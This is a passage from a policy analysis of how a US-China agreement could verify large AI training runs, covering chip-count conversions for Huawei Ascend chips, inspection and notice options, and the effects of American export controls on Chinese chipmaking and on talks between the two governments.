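A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 170,000 H100 equivalents for 100 days. Actual H100s would draw more than 210 megawatts before cooling, and Huawei's Ascend chips would need more for the same computing power. A new site of that size would be hard to hide, but Beijing could use existing data centres. If it spread the run across ten of them, each drawing 20 or 30 megawatts, satellite images might show no new construction and no obvious change in activity.

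People would be more likely to notice a centralised run because companies would lose chips they had been using, cloud customers would have to look elsewhere, and the project would need engineers from several firms. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of agreement. Both would be harder to arrange in China than in a country where employees can speak to journalists and foreign officials, so an agreement would need to protect people who came forward.

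The model could provide evidence of the training run afterwards, but only if China released its weights. Will DePue found traces of Blackwell chips in published Chinese models because he could download their weights. A state that trained a model for its own use would not need to publish the weights.

The remaining option is to monitor the chip factories. If monitors had recorded chips from production onward, a secret run would create a gap between the number of chips China had made and the number it could show to inspectors. A gap wouldn't prove that anyone was training a model, since chips also break or get lost, but inspectors could ask China to explain it without first finding a secret site.

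### Converting limits to Chinese chips

Most proposed limits use Nvidia's H100 as the yardstick. The Ascend 950DT counts as about 0.51 H100e, so the 16 H100e that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites equals about 32 Ascend 950DTs:

16 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 32

At 35% utilisation, that cluster would take nearly six years to reach their 10^24 FLOP limit:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35) ≈ 1.8 × 10^8 seconds, or 5.7 years

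The shorter figure of about two years for the same cluster matches calculations with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. Either run would be too slow to be much use to a developer. But 100 such clusters working together without losing speed would need only three weeks, so Scher and colleagues also want to track the total number of chips.

The next table converts the main limits, assuming that the 950DT, like the H100, works half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

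| Limit | H100s | Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e outside monitored sites (Scher and colleagues) | 16 | 32 |
| 12 million units of total processing performance (American rental rule) | 760 | 1,500 |
| 10^20 operations a second in one data centre (repealed American order) | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP in 100 days | 330 | 660 |
| 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | 3,300 | 6,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 33,000 | 66,000 |

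By this measure, DeepSeek's planned cluster would fall below the old American reporting threshold for data centres, even though it could complete a 10^26-operation training run in six weeks. A threshold based on cluster speed can miss a run that one based on total training compute would catch.

It would be simpler to write "32 chips" into an agreement, but chips get faster. The same number would allow much more compute every year or two:

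| 32 chips of this type | H100e | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT (2026) | 16 | 5.7 years |
| Ascend 960DT (planned for 2027) | 32 | 2.8 years |
| Ascend 970 (planned for 2028) | 58 | 19 months |
| Ascend 980 (planned for 2029) | 116 | 9 months |
| Nvidia B300 | 80 | 14 months |

A limit on the number of chips would favour the country with the faster ones. In 2026 an American company could have five times as much compute as a Chinese one under the same limit. Such a limit would also encourage designers to put more silicon into each package, which Huawei already plans to do.

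Counting by speed is fairer but still treats the 950PR and 950DT as equal, although the 950DT's faster memory makes it better for training. An agreement could set a limit in H100e and have technical staff rate each new chip, adding memory and network speed to the ratings if the differences became important.

### Does centralisation make a run easier to check?

If the state puts a training run at one large site, satellites have a better chance of finding it and inspectors have only one place to visit. Even if the chips are at several sites, one authority controls them and can declare the run, admit inspectors and answer for a breach. With a dozen competing companies, Beijing might have to find out what each was doing before it could do the same. A foreign government can also bargain with one authority over when a run starts or how large it is.

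Much of what outsiders know about Chinese AI training comes from competition between companies. Huawei published papers on its Pangu models and Meituan announced its run on 50,000 Chinese chips, disclosures that help companies attract customers, investors and staff. DeepSeek's chip order leaked to the press. A state project would have fewer reasons to disclose anything and could punish people who did. The state could also classify the work as military, giving China grounds to refuse inspections.

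Centralisation probably makes Chinese training runs easier to check if China has agreed to declare them, but harder to detect if it hasn't. Without an agreement, foreign governments would learn more from several companies that publish their work than from one secret project. Under an agreement, one accountable authority would be easier to deal with than several companies, especially if it kept the chips at a few sites.

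### A state-led American run

China would have even less control over an American run. It can't refuse Nvidia a licence to sell to American companies, and it has no part in their customer checks. Fleet Intelligence sends its readings to Nvidia, and the November requirement covers only neoclouds outside the United States. The Chip Security Act would require tracking for chips that leave the country. If Washington merged its leading AI companies into one project, Chinese officials would have to rely on satellite images, intelligence and whatever the Americans chose to publish.

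American companies now disclose a lot through financial reports, product launches and safety documents. A US government project could end much of that disclosure, just as a Chinese government project could in China. The US executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the US government no longer applies, and it never required them to inform the Chinese government.

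The size of the American chip supply makes the problem harder, and it would give Beijing more to worry about than Washington if both sides' audits were equally accurate. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100e this year. An audit that missed 1% of them would leave 230,000 unaccounted for, more than enough for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Missing 1% of China's 1.1 million would leave 11,000, which would need more than four years to complete the same run. Many American-made chips go to other countries, but the difference would remain large.

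An agreement that let Americans inspect Chinese factories and data centres would therefore need to give Chinese inspectors similar access to TSMC, Nvidia's packagers and American data centres. They would be especially unwelcome in Taiwan. Neutral inspectors might be easier for both sides to accept.

### Policy options for centralised runs

The main options differ in what they could do about a run on Chinese chips:

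| Option | What it could do | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny inputs | Slow the production of new chips | The United States and the countries that supply tools and memory | China keeps the chips it has and need not say how it uses them |
| Require notice | Reveal the size and timing of declared runs | China, and the United States if the duty is mutual | A secret run remains secret |
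| Cap size | Forbid the largest runs | Both countries | A low cap requires nearly complete accounting and becomes weaker as training gets more efficient |
| Exchange inspectors | Count chips and check declared work | Both countries and their developers | Inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets |
| Regulate capabilities | Restrict models that can do dangerous things | Both countries and their developers | Tests are immature, and a state could hide its best model |

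Denying inputs is the only option that doesn't require China's cooperation. Scher and Thiergart accept that international cooperation may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserve the American lead, because Washington could then control frontier development through its own laws. That argument weakens once China can complete a dangerous run on its own chips. Whether it can do so now depends on what size of run counts as dangerous, since Chinese chips could already supply a run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 5 × 10^27.

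A duty to give notice would be the least demanding measure for both governments. Before a run above an agreed size, each would tell the other the sites, the number and type of chips, the start date and the expected training compute. The other side could check whether the figures were consistent. If China declared that 330,000 Ascend 950DTs would spend 100 days on a run of 10^26 FLOP, the implied utilisation would be only 7%, and American officials could ask what else the chips were being used for. Satellite and power evidence would help them judge whether the declared sites were large enough.

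A cap on the size of training runs would do more to prevent danger, but its level largely determines whether anyone could verify it. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would leave inspectors considerable room for error, while the 10^24 cap in the MIRI draft would leave almost none. Officials would also have to lower any cap as developers learned to get more from the same compute. Exchanging inspectors is better seen as a way to make either promise believable than as a separate option.

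Regulating models by what they can do, instead of by how much compute their training took, would directly address the problem of efficiency. In the United States, a House proposal called the FRONTIER Act would set minimum federal safeguards for the most powerful models, according to Kasanmascheff. Such a law wouldn't apply to a model that the Chinese state trained and kept for itself.

If governments tested each other's models, evaluators would need to know that they were testing the real model and not a weaker substitute. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and confirming that the weights match those in use. Nvidia's chips have an early version of this protection, though it may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Huawei's Ascend chips would need an equivalent that foreign evaluators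 trusted.

Even with a secure test, evaluators can't find a capability they don't know how to measure. Testing also comes after training, when someone may already have stolen or used the model. Capability tests therefore work better alongside limits on compute than in place of them. With notice of a large run, evaluators would know when to expect a model worth testing, and they could use the training compute to estimate roughly how capable it might be.

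These options also need different amounts of preparation. Governments could exchange notices almost at once, but a useful chip registry depends on records that start at the factory. Every chip that China and the United States produce without such records is one more that inspectors would later have to find.

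## What export controls do to Chinese chipmaking and to the chance of an agreement

American export controls affect both how many AI chips China makes and whether it would ever let foreigners count them. Critics argue that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, because buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips turn to Huawei, Cambricon and Biren. Supporters argue that the controls slow it by keeping the best chipmaking tools and memory out of Chinese factories. Both can be right, since controls on finished chips raise demand for Chinese ones, while controls on tools and memory limit how many China can supply. The controls' effect on diplomacy is also disputed. They may give Washington something to trade for limits on AI, or they may convince Beijing that such limits are another way to hold China back.

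### Self-reliance policy before October 2022

China would have done a great deal to build its own chip industry without the controls, and any estimate of their effect has to account for that. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces the goal of self-sufficiency in chip technology to a 2006 national science plan, and notes that the toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. The largest programme began in 2014 and 2015. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts its public funding so far at about $150 billion, nearly three times what the American CHIPS and Science Act authorised in 2022.

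American pressure also began before October 2022. Washington restricted exports to the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and to Huawei in 2019, which CSIS calls a landmark for China's national security officials. Some Chinese spending in 2020 and 2021 may have been a response to those restrictions, so even the years just before October 2022 don't show what China would have done without export controls.

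Years of spending by Beijing built a larger chip industry, but Chinese companies still preferred foreign products. The government wanted domestic suppliers to meet 70% of China's chip needs by the end of 2025, but they met about 30%. Chinese toolmakers held only 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened. The best argument that export controls accelerated Chinese chipmaking is that the fear of losing foreign chips gave customers a reason to switch to domestic suppliers.

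### Demand after the controls

CSIS concludes that export controls may be strengthening China's chip industry in ways that decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. It reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, though it thinks the gains probably came from tools for older processes. At least nine Chinese AI chip designers have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 chips, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E.

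However, Beijing's own orders also pushed buyers towards Chinese chips. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. In 2025 officials ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Trivium's *Doing Their Own Work Well* says the vast majority of Chinese data centres take some state money. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that new subsidies cut power bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres, after companies complained that Chinese chips used more electricity.

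American controls may have prompted these orders, but Beijing might have given them anyway. When Washington relaxed the controls, Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to license and went on promoting Chinese chips. This could mean that the controls never mattered much, or that they permanently convinced Chinese officials to favor domestic chips, in which case lifting the controls would not undo the effect.

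The November 2026 rule on rented computing power is a slightly cleaner test because it came suddenly. The next day, shares in SMIC rose by as much as 9%, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Investors evidently expected the rule to help Chinese chipmakers and hurt the companies that need chips. But share prices reflect expected profits, and a foundry that can't meet demand may earn more by raising prices without making more chips.

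### Supply after the controls

Export controls have affected supply most clearly by keeping EUV machines from SMIC, whose transistors therefore remain about half as dense as TSMC's. Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. It is a laboratory prototype, still a long way from a machine that factories could use. If it led to one before 2030, the control that supporters consider most successful would have failed.

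The effect of the memory controls is easier to estimate. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, and SMIC would have to make about 11 times as many logic dies. But the calculation gives a rough idea of how much Huawei could gain if it could buy Korean memory freely.

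Extra customers can't make up for a shortage that large in the next few years, because Huawei already sells everything it makes. Over a longer period, they could help by paying for new factories and making Chinese memory worth improving. CXMT would have less reason to produce HBM at yields of 20% to 30% if Chinese designers could order better memory from SK Hynix. The control that blocks those orders creates a market for Chinese HBM, but it also makes HBM harder for Chinese firms to manufacture.

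### Why the usual figures don't settle it

Both sides point to revenue, equipment purchases, factory capacity and late products. Each figure has at least one other plausible explanation:

| Evidence | Usual interpretation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chip revenue rises from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion | Controls send buyers to Huawei | Higher prices, the worldwide AI boom and Beijing's import limits |
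| Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market rises from 25% to 35% | Chipmakers are replacing foreign tools | Stockpiling may have raised the foreign share in 2024 |
| China spends $38 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024 | Controls speed up factory building | Companies bought early what they would have bought later |
| SMIC plans a fivefold increase in advanced capacity | Controls attract investment | State funding began earlier, and a plan is not output |
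| Huawei's 950DT is late and most of CXMT's HBM3E is unusable | Controls slow production | New products are often late, and early yields are often low |
| China's chip output falls 9.8% in 2022 | Controls hurt the industry | The broad controls covered less than three months of that year |

A simple comparison of the years before and after October 2022 also can't separate the effect of the controls from that of rising demand for AI chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first broad controls, and demand then rose almost everywhere. Chinese demand would have grown a lot even without the controls.

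### Studies with a comparison group

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of export controls by comparing companies affected by them with similar companies that were not. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule on goods that China's military might use. Officials first proposed to control 77 categories of goods, then dropped 18. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

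Relative to the comparison group, affected companies' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90%. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, while their sales fell by 3.4%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed 361% more patent applications related to those goods.

The 361% increase amounts to 0.07 extra applications per supplier each year, a rise from about one such application for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. The researchers identified suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, so they could have missed companies that failed before then. When they compared only closely matched importers, the rise in patents remained statistically significant, but the rise in research spending did not.

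This is still the best evidence that controls make Chinese companies try harder, but it doesn't show that those companies would catch up in AI chips. More patents don't necessarily mean better chips, and few goods are as hard to replace as an EUV machine. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that being put on the U.S. Entity List cut Chinese companies' revenue by 58%, their workforce by 33% and their assets by 36%, without a clear effect on their solvency. The industry may have lost less than these figures suggest, because the researchers couldn't see whether the companies moved business to new, related firms. They also cite several studies that found more research and patenting after a listing. Both findings can be true, since a company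 can shrink and still put more effort into replacing what it has lost.

Controls may also reduce what China learns from foreigners. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applicants filed 12% to 40% fewer patents in China in the fields that US restrictions affected.

### Results that would help settle it

Better evidence could come from the next few years:

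| Result to watch | Would support acceleration | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases if both governments allow sales | Buyers return to Nvidia, and Chinese designers lose orders and cut investment | Chinese designers keep their orders and investment plans |
| HBM output while equipment controls continue | CXMT reaches high yields with Chinese tools, sooner than analysts expected | Yields stay low or new production lines stand unfinished |
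| Tools that Washington controls and similar ones it doesn't | Chinese toolmakers gain faster where controls apply | They gain as fast or faster where controls don't apply |

Hybrid bonding is an early example for the last row, because Naura introduced its own hybrid bonding machine even though American controls don't cover most foreign ones. It may have done so because Beijing wants Chinese tools in any case, or because Chinese companies expect Washington to restrict these machines next. Even a good comparison will be hard to interpret if companies prepare for controls that don't exist yet.

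### The case for leverage

Washington can offer to relax export controls on something Beijing wants in exchange for limits on AI. The MIRI draft agreement and Belfield's chip pact both rely on such a trade. Chinese officials have asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so memory at least has some bargaining value. An agreement could release chips or memory in yearly instalments while inspections went ahead, which would give Beijing a reason to comply.

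Controls might also help by making Washington feel secure enough to talk, though a government that feels safely ahead has less reason to accept limits on itself. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions on AI. But Chan thinks a grand bargain or arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

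The trade would work only if Beijing believed that Washington would keep supplying the chips. Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 give Beijing reason to doubt that it would.

### The case for distrust

An American proposal to cap training compute can look to a Chinese official like a request to accept by treaty the limits that export controls already try to impose. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University described it as part of a policy of "technological containment", driven by domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. Someone who sees American policy this way could suspect that inspectors asking to count chips were really looking for the next thing to restrict.

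This suspicion has some basis in how Washington made the rule. The Commerce Department said it wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Global Times cited a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed it through. Bessent has also been publicly explaining what Washington wants from the AI talks, so Beijing has good reason to see the controls and the safety proposals as parts of one policy.

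### What the two governments traded in 2025 and 2026

Chip controls are already part of a bargain between the United States and China, but that bargain is over minerals. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls. In September 2025 the United States extended some of its controls to subsidiaries of companies on its export restriction lists. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) reports that China's Commerce Ministry presented them partly as a response to the American move. The controls also covered some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value.

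Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce. China suspended the minerals ban in November 2025 and paused its additional rare-earth controls. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept exporting the minerals. China makes 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, which gives it leverage too. If Washington gives up controls to secure minerals, it can't offer the same concession again in exchange for limits on AI.

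The H200 sales don't show whether China would accept such limits in exchange for chips, because Washington asked only for a fee and conditions on the chips' use. Beijing hasn't seemed eager for the chips. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to TechRadar, though Beijing's import limits explain at least part of the low demand. In late November a reporter asked Guo whether China was in talks to buy the less advanced chips Trump was willing to sell. He replied only that China had already made its position on export controls clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

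China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI in September during economic and trade consultations. Combining the talks would make it practical to exchange access to chips for limits on AI, but it also makes it easy for both governments to treat AI as one more item in a tariff negotiation.

### The talks that survived the November rule

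Distrust over chips did not stop talks on AI after the rule of 16 November. China's Commerce Ministry responded by threatening countermeasures, but it also asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation", as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports. Xi met Trump two days later. China's account of the meeting called for coordination on AI safety and didn't mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

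On 24 November, China extended its pause on the minerals ban until 27 January 2027, although it could have retaliated by letting the pause expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was showing "some patience" but still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the dispute over AI separate from the trade truce, and that it "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington goes further. Both spoke to Bloomberg, whose report Hindustan Times published as *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

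This is only modest evidence against the strongest version of the distrust argument, because Beijing had other reasons to stay calm, including tariff relief and a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Nvidia also reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, after lobbying by Trump. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this a "huge victory" for China because it suggested that Trump still favours chip exports.

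The talks also required little of either side. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that frequent summits should be judged by whether they lead to working arrangements. Distrust would matter far more if foreign inspectors wanted to enter a Huawei packaging plant, which neither government has publicly proposed. The United States also doesn't seem to have tried to use its leverage in Shenzhen. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) cites American officials who said beforehand that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi.

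Beijing is also developing its own export controls. In October it published draft rules covering 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). The list includes AI chips and large language models, although companies could still export most of the technologies with few restrictions. The rules would give Beijing more to bargain with and more ways to retaliate.

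### Does the leverage shrink?

American chips become less valuable to Beijing as Chinese chips improve. Liu and colleagues warn that controls may erode American leverage if they lead to more innovation in China, giving both countries more reason to separate. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says Beijing's priority is to end its dependence on the United States "within the next two to three years". Tang and Tran add that strict conditions on sales may shorten the time that China depends on American chips.

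Chinese factories already provided about 60% of the computing power that Chinese developers gained in 2026, not counting smuggled chips, whose number nobody knows. Withholding American chips can't prevent China from doing a training run of 10^26 FLOP, because it has enough of its own chips.

For several years, access to American chips could still be a large incentive for China to make an agreement. Five per cent of Nvidia's expected 2028 output would be equivalent to nearly 5 million H100s, about five times what Huawei could make that year with Chinese HBM. But Beijing could become unwilling to depend on American chips long before it stops needing them. Washington might then have little to gain by offering them, even if it held most of the world's supply.

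The case that export controls give Washington leverage would be much stronger if Beijing offered notice of large training runs, or a visit to a data centre, in return for memory, tools or chips, and weaker if Washington credibly offered such a trade and Beijing refused. If Chinese negotiators stopped asking for HBM as CXMT's yields improved, that would suggest the leverage was shrinking.

The next test of whether the controls deepen distrust will come soon. The trade truce expires on 10 January and the pause on the minerals ban on 27 January, and foreign data centres with large Chinese customers need American licences by 17 February. If Beijing suspended the AI dialogue or refused to staff the incident channel after Washington began enforcing the licence rule, the controls would have done the damage their critics expect.
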